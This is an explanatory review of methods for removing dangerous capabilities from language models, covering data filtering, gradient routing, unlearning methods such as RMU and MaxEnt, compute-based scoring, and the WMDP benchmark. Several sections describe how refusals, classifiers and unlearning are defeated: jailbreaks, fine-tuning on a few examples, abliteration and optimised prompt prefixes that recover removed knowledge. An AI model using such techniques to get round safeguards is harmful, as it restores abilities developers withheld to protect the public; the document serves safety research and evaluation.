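# Removing dangerous capabilities from language models, and comparing the methods fairly

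## What removing a capability means and how it is scored

Capability removal means trying to make a language model unable to do a certain kind of task without changing its other abilities. The tasks are mostly ones that could help someone do serious harm, such as advanced work with viruses or attacks on computer systems. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It gets nearly all its knowledge by learning to predict text in huge collections of web pages, code and scientific papers, and it picks up whatever they contain.

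Much of that content is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for good or harm. The knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and skill at attacking networks is also skill at defending them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) argue that developers face a dilemma, because releasing a model with such abilities invites misuse and withholding it gives up the benefits. They propose access control, in which a vetted biosecurity laboratory would get a version of the model with advanced virology and everyone else would get a version without it. They call the set of abilities that a version should have its capability profile. The scheme requires a way to make the version without virology and a way to measure how far the removal succeeded.

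### Why refusals leave the knowledge in place

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across the whole collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn the pretrained model into an assistant and to teach it to refuse certain requests.

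Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge largely intact. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mainly draws them out in a usable form. On that view, refusal is a learned behavior, and the model keeps the underlying ability. Users can bypass the refusal with prompts written for that purpose, called jailbreaks, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can train it away.

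Output classifiers are separate programs that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. They protect a model only when the developer runs it on its own machines, because anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, retrain them, and run the model without the classifier. Determined users have also found ways past classifiers on developers' own services. In a blog post on their work, Roland and colleagues call refusals and classifiers "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has", and add that developers must retune them for every release.

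Refusals and classifiers still have advantages over removal. They cost much less than a new pretraining run, and they can be selective. For example, a classifier can block a request to make a pathogen more dangerous but allow a question about flu vaccines. Removal takes the subject away from honest and dishonest users alike, but it might still work when an attacker has the model's weights.

### Where developers can intervene

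A developer can act on the data before training, on the parameters during training, or on the finished weights.

Data filtering acts on the training data by identifying the text that teaches the unwanted capability and leaving it out of pretraining. Post-hoc unlearning acts on the finished weights by training the complete model further so that it does badly on the unwanted subject. Unlearning takes by far the least compute of the options because it needs no new pretraining run.

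The approach in between aims to confine what a model learns about an unwanted subject to parameters that the developer can later remove. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. In gradient routing, text on the unwanted subject updates only certain parameters, often a reserved part of the MLP layers, so that the developer can delete them later. GRAM, the method for which Roland and colleagues devised the compute ratio explained below, adds a small auxiliary module to the MLP layers for each sensitive subject. A LoRA adapter can serve a similar purpose. LoRA fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, which the developer can detach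 again.

Researchers usually judge all these methods against a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, because such a model has no hidden knowledge of that data for an attacker to uncover. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, treat a perfectly filtered model as the ideal and say they do not expect their own method, a form of gradient routing, to beat it. The drawback of training from scratch is that each capability profile needs its own pretraining run. Most other methods are meant to get close to the same result with less compute.

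The filtered model is an imperfect reference, because labelling errors can leave some of the dangerous material in its training data. Even a model that has never read a virology paper knows English grammar, the conventions of scientific writing and a good deal of neighbouring biology, all of which help it predict the next word of one. Roland and colleagues suspect that in small models most of the improvement on any subject comes from general language structure. They define the ideal removal score as zero, but the filtered model's score is a more realistic target. They also concede that when a dangerous ability shares most of its content with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate the two cleanly.

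### Forget, retain and core

Researchers testing a removal method have to specify a forget domain, the subject whose capability they want to remove, and retain domains, the subjects whose capabilities they want to keep. Retain domains are more informative when they are close to the forget domain, because collateral damage is likely to appear there first. Core data is the general text that every version of the model learns from.

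Papers define these categories differently. Roland and colleagues use a mixture of web text, code and general scientific papers as core data, and vary which of four specialised subjects are retained. For example, a version that keeps virology has virology as its retain domain and the other three subjects as forget domains. Rathi and Radford treat medicine as the forget domain and everything else as the retain domain, and they monitor biology as the related subject most at risk. Shilov and colleagues remove biology and report results separately for closely related retained text (medicine, chemistry, the environment) and more distant retained text (culture, geography, history).

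Researchers have to decide which topics count as part of the domain they want to remove. Rathi and Radford count virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy, so their results on "removing medicine" are specific to that definition.

Medicine is a proxy domain here, a harmless subject standing in for a dangerous one. The researchers say they use a proxy because their models are small, though ethics and secrecy are also obvious reasons. Small models do badly on dangerous tasks even when nothing has been removed, so those tasks can't show whether removal worked. Rathi and Radford had this problem even with medicine. Their models of up to 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to a selection of educational pages to get a usable baseline. Shilov and colleagues likewise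 judged their models too small for direct tests of dangerous knowledge.

Proxies are less realistic than the hazardous material they stand in for. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the text in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, who think that real hazardous material would be rarer. Roland and colleagues use more realistic material, published papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, though their fourth subject, the programming language Lisp, is a proxy for a private codebase.

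### Loss and compute

Most of these experiments score a model by its cross-entropy loss. The researchers take text that the model has not seen, ask at each position what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 3.98 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 54 for the correct token, and a loss of 4.20 to about 1 in 67. Successful removal leaves the loss high on the forget domain and low everywhere else.

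Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The usual estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter, each token takes about two operations to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

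Those are the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built to test a theory about how to spend a fixed budget. A developer can buy a bigger model or more text. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and Chinchilla duly outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same compute. The reasoning starts from a formula for the loss:

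L(N, D) = E + p/N^α + q/D^β

Training cannot reduce the loss below E, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little text. If the budget fixes the product N × D, the loss is lowest where αp/N^α equals βq/D^β. With equal exponents, this simplifies to D/N = (q/p)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives α as about 0.35 and q as about 2.85 times p, which reproduces the familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

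Training at that ratio is called compute-optimal, but as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models well past 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. The scaling experiments by Roland et al., Rathi et al. and Shilov et al. all follow the rule, so their results describe models trained on less text per parameter than many that companies deploy.

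### The compute ratio

Differences in loss are hard to interpret. A gap of 0.2 nats might be trivial or enormous, depending on how low the loss already is. Shilov and colleagues give the example that lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2.

Roland and colleagues therefore translate loss into training time. They take a baseline, an ordinary transformer trained on all the data including the forget domains, and find the point in its training when it had the same loss as the model under test. The compute ratio is that point as a share of the baseline's full training run. A model with a ratio of 0.5 on virology predicts virology text as well as the baseline did halfway through training. A good method scores near 1 or above on core and retain domains and as low as possible on forget domains.

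To compute it, they measure the baseline's loss on each domain about 100 times during training, at equal intervals, and fit a curve to the measurements:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−a)

The variable s is the number of training steps so far. A, s₀ and a are constants that the fit supplies separately for each domain, and a governs how fast the loss falls. Solving for s gives the number of steps that the baseline needed to reach any given loss:

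s = (A/L)^(1/a) − s₀

They use this formula to convert the final losses of the tested model and the baseline into numbers of steps, then divide the tested model's number by the baseline's. All points on the curve belong to a model of one size, so steps are proportional to compute. They use the baseline's fitted number of steps rather than the number it actually took, so an error in the curve affects both numbers and largely cancels.

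When s₀ is zero, A drops out as well and the compute ratio is just (baseline loss / model loss)^(1/a). Some invented cases show how it behaves:

| Baseline's final loss | Tested model's loss | Gap | a | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.98 | 4.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 3.98 | 4.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 2.00 | 2.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The gap in loss is 0.22 nats in every row, so a table of raw losses would make the three cases look alike. In the second row, the baseline was learning more slowly, so the gap represents a much larger part of its training. In the third row, the exponent is back at 0.10, but the losses are lower, and the same improvement takes more training at lower losses.

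The conversion also magnifies noise. A 1 percent error in the loss changes the ratio by about 10 percent when a is 0.10 and about 20 percent when a is 0.05. Roland and colleagues repeat most of their runs with three random seeds and report the spread, but their intervals don't include uncertainty in the baseline's curve. Small differences between two methods' ratios probably deserve little weight.

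The curve has no floor like the E in the Chinchilla formula. The floor was left out deliberately, so that the formula can give a ratio above 1 to a model that does better than the baseline ever did. Such ratios are less certain because they extrapolate beyond anything measured. If a floor exists, they probably understate how much longer the baseline would have had to train.

The other feature is the learning rate schedule. In these runs the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each step, stays high for most of training and falls only over the last tenth. Loss usually improves noticeably during that final stretch, so the baseline at its halfway point is worse than a model whose training was planned to stop there. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means that the tested model matches this particular baseline run at its halfway point, not that it is as good as a model trained with half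 the compute.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford also convert loss into compute, but they use a different curve. They train a series of unfiltered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on the compute-optimal amount of text. They plot each finished model's training compute against its loss on medical text, on logarithmic axes, and join the points with straight lines. For a filtered model trained with compute C_f, they look up C_b, the compute at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss.

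Compute slowdown is C_f/C_b, the number of times more compute that filtered training needs to reach a given loss on the forget domain. The paper's headline result, a 7,000-fold slowdown for the largest model, uses this ratio, but its appendix gives the reciprocal, C_b/C_f, which is below 1 whenever filtering has worked. Under the 20-token rule, compute grows with the square of model size, so a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, trained on about 84 times less text. The filtered model of 1.8 billion parameters therefore predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model of about 22 million.

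Slowdown is close to one divided by the compute ratio when the drop in ability is small, but not when it is large. The compute ratio is measured along the training of one large model, whose early checkpoints are too large for the little text they have been trained on. Slowdown compares finished models of different sizes, each well suited to the amount of compute used to train it. A small model of this kind reaches a high loss with less compute than a large model needs to reach the same loss partway through training.

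Under the Chinchilla formula, the same removal can look more than twice as strong when it is scored against compute-optimal models of different sizes instead of earlier points in the baseline's training run. If removal doubles the part of the loss above the floor, and both exponents are 0.35, the baseline reached the resulting loss after about 1/23 of its training. The compute-optimal model with that loss used less than 1/50 of the baseline's compute.

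Shilov and colleagues use a third version, which they call compute penalty. Like slowdown, it compares models of different sizes, here four unfiltered models with 34 to 254 million parameters. They report the saving in compute as a percentage, which makes large penalties look closer together than they are. A penalty of 95 percent means the baseline could have reached the same loss with 5 percent of its compute, a factor of 20, while 99 percent means a factor of 100.

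### Relative removal and absolute ability

All three measures compare a model with what ordinary training would have produced. A larger model can therefore score better on removal than a smaller one and still be more capable in the subject that was meant to be removed.

In a made-up example, a small baseline model has a loss of 4.0 on virology text and a small filtered model has a loss of 4.2. With an exponent of 0.1, the filtered model has a compute ratio of 0.61. A large baseline has a loss of 3.0 and a large filtered model has a loss of 3.6, for a ratio of 0.16. Removal looks far more thorough in the large model, yet the large filtered model predicts virology text better than the small baseline, which was trained on virology papers. This pattern also occurs in real models. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues report that removal improves with scale, but they caution that their bigger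 models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the loss of each of two models falls as a power of compute, the ratio between the losses is also a power of compute, with an exponent equal to the difference between the original two. Both losses can therefore keep falling while the ratio between them grows. Rathi and Radford see this in their filtered models, whose loss on medical text falls with compute, but more slowly than the baseline's.

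The relative view seems clearly better for comparing methods. Absolute loss depends on how predictable a subject's prose is and how good the model is at language in general, and a removal method should not get credit or blame for either. But the relative view can mislead when we are deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a filtered model may still give an attacker enough help, even if an unfiltered version would have given more.

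Loss on virology papers is also only a proxy for the ability to carry out harmful tasks, which is what removal is meant to prevent. There is decent evidence that loss and ability go together. Held and colleagues trained 255 models and found that loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, predicts accuracy on it, including for models from other developers. However, what they scored mattered a great deal. Scale explained 61 percent of the variation in loss when they scored the letter of the answer together with its text, but only 28 percent when they scored the letter alone.

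That evidence comes from ordinary models, and a model altered to raise its loss is a harder case. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that cross-entropy measures the probability of the correct token but not its rank among the alternatives. If an intervention cuts the probability of a correct answer from 60 percent to 10 percent, and every other answer stays below 10 percent, the loss rises by 1.8 nats, but a user who always takes the model's most likely answer sees no change.

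A model can have a high loss on biology text simply because it gives the relevant words near-zero probability. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues train a small adjustment to the model's output probabilities before measuring loss. They also check that the higher loss is spread over many biology tokens rather than concentrated in a few. Rathi and Radford worry that loss may overstate how well one of their own methods works, because that method acts directly on the loss of medical tokens. They therefore also test their 1.8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice and open-ended medical questions. They could not do this with their smaller models, because even the unfiltered baselines answered too poorly for a useful comparison.

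## Unlearning applied to a finished model

Developers often discover a dangerous ability only when they run safety evaluations on the trained model. Filtering the data at that point would require a new pretraining run, whereas post-hoc unlearning typically takes a few hundred to a few thousand further training steps. Roland and colleagues, for example, ran the unlearning method in their comparison for 2,000 steps per capability profile. People who downloaded a model without its training data can also use unlearning.

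Most of these methods train on two sets of text at once, a forget set and a retain set. One part of the loss function disrupts how the model processes the forget text, and the other preserves how it processes the retain text. The methods differ mainly in which aspect of the processing they disrupt.

### RMU

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model to produce the same meaningless representation at one chosen layer for all forget text. A representation is the long list of numbers that a transformer layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer.

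It begins by drawing a random direction u, a vector of length one, and multiplying it by a fixed number c. The target c·u then stays the same throughout. At each training step, the method measures how far the representations of some forget text are from the target. It also measures how far the representations of some retain text have drifted from those in a frozen copy of the original model. It adjusts the weights to shrink both distances:

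loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the representation in the edited model, h₀ is the one in the frozen copy, and α sets how strongly the method keeps h close to h₀ on retain text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the same target and the same term that keeps the edited model close to the original.

If the edit succeeds, the later layers get the same input whatever the forget text was about, so they have nothing to base a prediction on. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, formalizes this by proving that RMU's forget term, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on a measure of statistical dependence between the representations and the tokens that come next. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024)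 suggests that RMU works when the number c is larger than the usual length of the forget text's representations at the chosen layer. That length varies from layer to layer, so c has to be chosen with the layer in mind.

### MaxEnt

MaxEnt, from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), spoils the model's predictions directly by training it to guess at random on forget text, as a network with random weights would. It measures guessing by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all the tokens that could come next. With K tokens in the vocabulary, entropy is highest, at ln K, when each has probability 1/K. The forget term is the average of ln K − H over all positions, and the method adds the ordinary training loss on retain text.

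Gradient ascent, an older method, reverses training by raising the loss on the forget text. That loss has no upper limit, so training can continue until it wrecks the model. When a method raises entropy instead, the updates shrink as the model approaches the maximum. Yuan and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict how a model retrained without the forget text would behave. When they examined a stand-in for such a model, a grader judged 74 percent of its answers on the forgotten subject to be hallucinations.

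Their own aim was to protect privacy and copyright. In one test they made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model forget 20 real people. Its accuracy on a trivia quiz fell from 51 to 49 percent, while the four older methods of the same type cut it to 7 percent or less. The side effects were still noticeable. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76 to 70 percent, and a combined score for questions about people the model was supposed to remember fell from 0.61 to 0.49.

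MaxEnt can produce very high losses on forget text. In one run in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the loss on forget text rose from 3.47 to 11.33 nats, while the loss on retain text barely moved, from 4.936 to 4.944. A loss of 11.33 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 83,000 for the correct token. A model that had never seen the forget text would do much better because it would still know the language. The high loss therefore mostly reflects how strongly MaxEnt changed the model's predictions, and is weak evidence of what knowledge is left in the weights. Consistent with this, Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's effect.

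Training a model all the way to uniform guessing may also needlessly harm retained skills that use the same weights. *BLADE* (2026) stops raising the entropy on a forget token once it reaches 70 percent of the maximum, after which only the retain loss shapes the model.

### WMDP and the first results

RMU grew out of work on a benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions stand in for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Most earlier evaluations of this kind were private, so outside researchers had no common way to test unlearning.

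The early version of WMDP had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to write. Experts first worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions on knowledge that comes before, borders on or forms part of the hazardous material. They removed anything they considered sensitive, and used the 122 biology questions removed this way as a private check. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, because it may still be unable to put the knowledge together into a plan.

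The early version of the paper used CUT, a forerunner of RMU that computed its target from prompts about novices and experts instead of choosing one at random. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Overall accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. Scores on its college biology questions held up, but scores on its introductory virology and computer security questions dropped sharply. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text as their retain set because training on retain text closer to the forget domain tended to restore the forgotten material.

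They also tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal representations did little better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts broke the original version of a larger model in under 50 steps, but failed on the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. At the time this looked like good evidence that the knowledge was gone.

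Later that year, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, overcame the unlearning in the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B with attacks adapted to it. For comparison, they also trained one model to refuse hazardous questions and another with NPO (negative preference optimization), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten relative to the original model. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4 percent on WMDP biology and 58.1 percent on MMLU.

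| Accuracy, percent | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, no attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After deleting certain directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| With an optimised prefix added to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Ten examples from a set chosen to exclude the hazardous material cannot have taught the model the answers, so the knowledge must have been there already. RMU reduced general ability the least of the three methods, but it was also the easiest to reverse, and in this test it offered no more protection than refusal training. NPO was somewhat harder to reverse but reduced general ability more. The earlier jailbreak search's failure probably had little to do with missing knowledge, since Łucki and colleagues note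 that noise in the representations can defeat the standard version of that attack.

### Telling retrieval from relearning

Fine-tuning on the forgotten subject itself is harder to interpret. If a model answers virology questions after training on virology papers, the training may have exposed hidden knowledge or taught the model virology. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between the two.

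In one test of unlearning, researchers chose facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. They made a model unlearn all of them, then divided them into five groups of 157. They fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the dates of 628 events doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the model does well on the fifth group, those facts must have stayed in its weights after unlearning.

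Their score, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after this retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They tested RMU, a version of gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 percent. Recovery was often high even without the retain term, so protecting other knowledge doesn't explain why the facts could be recovered.

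The 88 percent recovery rate slightly overstates how much came back, because the ratio doesn't subtract guessing. If the original model scored 64 percent on four-choice questions, a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still score about 25 percent by guessing, for a recovery rate of 39 percent. A rate of 88 percent would then mean that about four fifths of the accuracy above chance had come back.

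A control experiment supports the design. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, divided them into five groups, and retrained a model that had never seen any of them on four of the groups. It scored at most 31 percent on the fifth. They also taught a model these birth years by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three unlearning methods. Facts added late seem to be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, so benchmarks that rely on invented facts may overstate how well unlearning works.

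A high recovery rate on this test shows that the knowledge was hidden, but a low rate doesn't show that it is gone, since a method could hide each fact in a different place. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it can't be used for skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on some programming problems helps with others.

### A worst-case test

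*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test, a series of experiments at the AI company Reflection covering both facts and a skill. Proud and Fram wanted an edit that a developer could apply after an evaluation flags a dangerous ability, that would survive attack once the weights were public, and that would leave neighbouring skills intact. Nothing they tried met all three requirements.

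They used public models of 67 million to 8 billion parameters and only harmless subjects. The facts were mostly about geography and film directors, and the skill was programming in Perl, which they scored by running the programs against tests. An edit θ passes if it satisfies two conditions:

damage to retained skills ≤ ε

max over attacks a and question formats f of score_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ

The attacks must stay within a fixed budget, and "cast" means converting the weights to the numerical precision in which people will run the model. Because the test takes the maximum, an edit fails if even one attack succeeds or one kind of question still draws out the answer. For Perl, the allowed damage was a drop of less than 0.10 in the share of problems solved in each of Python and Bash, and a rise of less than 0.05 nats in the loss on general text.

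The attacks were fine-tuning and abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the direction in the model's representations that triggers refusal. A failure under this criterion is fairly conclusive because it takes only one successful attack, but a pass would only hold for the attacks and formats tested.

### Facts that survive a change of question

In the first experiment, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse geography questions and to give a plausible wrong place name if an attacker removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. But in another test, a much smaller model generated a list of possible answers, and the edited model answered a Yes/No question about each one. When the true answer was on the list, the edited model picked it 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent for the unedited model.

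This shows that the knowledge survived, but an attacker would have gained little from it. Across all the facts, including those whose right answer wasn't on the list, the edited model found the right answer for 83.7 percent, while the small model's majority answer was right for 85.2 percent. For obscure technical knowledge, an attacker may not have a second model that can produce the right candidate.

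RMU had the same weakness. In its deepest edits, at layer 27, the true answer ranked first among the possible completions only 47 to 60 percent of the time. Ranking the same candidates by the probability of "Yes" put the true answer first for every fact in all eight runs. The edits had evidently disrupted the route from question to answer more than the association itself. All 24 RMU edits in this experiment also exceeded the limits on collateral damage.

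The film director results support the same conclusion, but less clearly. After abliteration, five models with a defence against that attack named the correct director at most 46 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 61 percent for undefended models, but still ranked the right director first among four candidates at least 94 percent of the time. This gap between naming and ranking is hard to interpret because Proud and Fram kept only attacks that left ranking accuracy at 90 percent or above, and they measured the two abilities on different questions.

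They also found that training models to withstand abliteration did not protect them from fine-tuning. These models still refused in at least 89 percent of cases after abliteration, while the refusal rate of models with ordinary refusal training fell to zero. Fine-tuning broke both kinds within 8 steps, the smallest budget they measured.

### Perl: sudden collapse and quick recovery

Removing a skill raises the problem of when to stop. Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and tracked the share of 33 Perl problems the model could solve. The share started at 0.939 and declined slowly for more than 360 steps, then fell from 0.455 to 0.114 between steps 367 and 373.

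Part of the explanation may be that a program works only if all its parts do. If a program has 200 tokens that all have to be right, cutting the reliability of each from 99.9 to 99 percent cuts the chance of a working program from 82 to 13 percent. This can't be the full explanation, however, because edits to a single layer reduced the same score gradually. The failures also differed, as editing one layer produced broken programs that were still recognisable as Perl, while edits spread over all the layers led to truncated or empty replies.

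RepNoise, a related method that pushes representations towards random noise, was worse. In all eight runs, the model lost much of its remaining Perl ability in a single step. Later checkpoints' solve rate on Bash problems was 20 to 25 percentage points lower, more than twice the permitted damage.

A developer cannot reliably predict the collapse by watching the probability of correct Perl tokens. Proud and Fram measured how much Perl ability each model had lost when its average log-probability on correct answers had fallen by 0.249 nats. At that point, RepNoise had destroyed 76 to 93 percent of the original ability, while NPO had destroyed 8 to 15 percent. Comparisons of removal methods that rely on loss alone can therefore mislead.

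Gentler edits were easier to control. Proud and Fram made five runs for each of several choices of layers and looked for a stopping point at which the model had lost about half its Perl ability without breaching the damage limits. Edits to layer 6 alone reached such a point in all five runs, while wider edits did so in at most two of five. The choice of layers affected the strength of the edit, so the number of layers may not explain the difference. Proud and Fram picked these stopping points afterwards, from saved checkpoints. When they tried to stop all-layer edits during the run, three of five runs damaged the model's Bash ability before reaching the Perl target. After they added Bash to the retain set, all five new runs still damaged Bash ability first.

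The clean single-layer edits did not withstand a fine-tuning attack. Each of the five models regained at least half of its lost Perl performance after fine-tuning on 8 examples. Even before the attack, these models could still write a good deal of working Perl, because the edits were meant to remove only about half the ability.

The Perl knowledge was probably still in the weights, since 8 examples are far too few to teach a programming language from scratch. But a model already trained on Python and Bash can learn Perl more easily, and Deeb and Roger's design can't account for this. A controlled test would give the same 8 examples to a model that had never been trained on Perl, which would require a separate pretraining run.

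### Edits that disappear in rounding

Small edits can also be lost when a developer saves the model. Training usually keeps each weight in fp32, a 32-bit format, but developers commonly release and run models in bf16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Saving in bf16 rounds each weight to the nearest value the format can represent. If an edit moves a weight by less than half the gap between neighbouring values, the weight returns to its original value.

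The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows roughly in proportion to the weight, so a change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the weight is lost to rounding. Near 0.0123, for example, the gap is about 0.000061, so a change of 0.00001 is lost but a change of 0.0001 survives.

In early Perl runs with two unlearning methods, the drop in likelihood was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved bf16 copies than in the models in training. The developer would therefore have seen a larger effect than users of the released model. Rounding the stored weights may not explain the whole difference, because the arithmetic used to run the models also changed. A follow-up test across four methods was inconclusive.

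The evidence is clearer for attacks, which also make small changes to the weights. With 8 examples and the gentlest training setting, an attack on a Perl-unlearned model lost 82 percent of its gain when the weights were rounded to bf16, with a confidence interval from 51 to 107 percent. Attacks with stronger settings kept nearly all of their gain. Rounding doesn't protect against attackers, who can train harder or keep the weights in fp32. It is mostly a problem for developers, who may unknowingly release a model that has regained the ability they removed.

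Counting the rounded weights doesn't show how much behaviour has changed, either. In another experiment, conversion erased 37 to 41 percent of the changes that fine-tuning had made to a set of models, but the number of harmful requests they complied with, out of 200, changed by no more than 8. Tests should therefore cover the exact file and set-up that people will use. Proud and Fram also cite earlier work in which compressing a model to 4-bit weights brought unlearned information back.

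### Finding the knowledge before deleting it

Broad edits damage other skills because those skills use the same weights. Changing only the parameters that store the unwanted knowledge might avoid this damage. Proud and Fram tried four ways of finding and changing those parameters, but none clearly beat untargeted edits.

One method split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into components and looked for the ones responsible for each of 34 facts. Weak edits left the facts in place, and strong edits damaged neighbouring facts or performance on general text, even for the facts used to tune the method. A second method, tested on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lowered accuracy on film directors from 0.90 to about 0.68 before it damaged other film facts. Ordinary RMU lowered accuracy by about 0.70, but its side effects were not checked at that level of removal.

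The other two experiments gave more encouraging results, but controls cast doubt on them. PISCES, a method that edits features associated with a concept, seemed to resist recovery attacks better than RMU, but so did several edits of the same kind to randomly chosen features. This suggests that the type of edit may have produced the resistance. In the last experiment, resetting the input vectors for 140 names cut recall of the associated facts to 0.06. Copying in vectors from a similar model brought recall back to 0.82, but the copied vectors contained facts of their own, so it is unclear where the original knowledge was. The approach also needs a dedicated token for each name, and only 1 of the 307 names checked in Qwen3 had one.

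The main obstacle to unlearning may be finding the weights that store the unwanted knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models of 1 and 7 billion parameters with certain facts stored in known places. They trained the models on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups, and restricted the updates for each group to its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods mostly missed the right weights, and attacks recovered the details. When the researchers supplied the correct locations to a simple method, it erased the details well and resisted the attacks.

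That is good evidence that precise deletion can work when the location is known and the knowledge is confined to it. Ordinary pretraining guarantees neither. If a fact about a virus shares its weights with knowledge of harmless biology, deleting the fact would also damage that knowledge, even if we knew exactly where the fact was stored.

### What is left of the case for unlearning

Proud and Fram conclude that post-hoc unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today", and the evidence supports them. The case for unlearning is stronger when the model stays on the developer's servers. For this setting, Li and colleagues proposed a form of access control in which the public gets the unlearned model, so that a successful jailbreak would reach a model without the dangerous knowledge. Users of such a service can't delete directions from the activations, and the provider can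 restrict or screen fine-tuning. Some risk remains, since Łucki and colleagues found a prompt prefix that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9 percent, although they needed the weights to find it. Unlearning might still be a sensible extra layer of protection, since it needs few resources and a provider can apply it quickly.

The experiments leave open how well unlearning would remove dangerous capabilities. National capitals appear in countless documents, so a model may store them more redundantly than an obscure laboratory technique, and rare knowledge could be easier to erase. Hazardous work also involves long chains of steps, and disrupting a few of them might prevent the model from completing the task even if it keeps most of the facts. But the Reflection models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models could have more ways to reconstruct what an edit removed. None of the experiments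 used real weapons-related tasks, and several of the Reflection results come from a single run or from problems also used to choose the edit.

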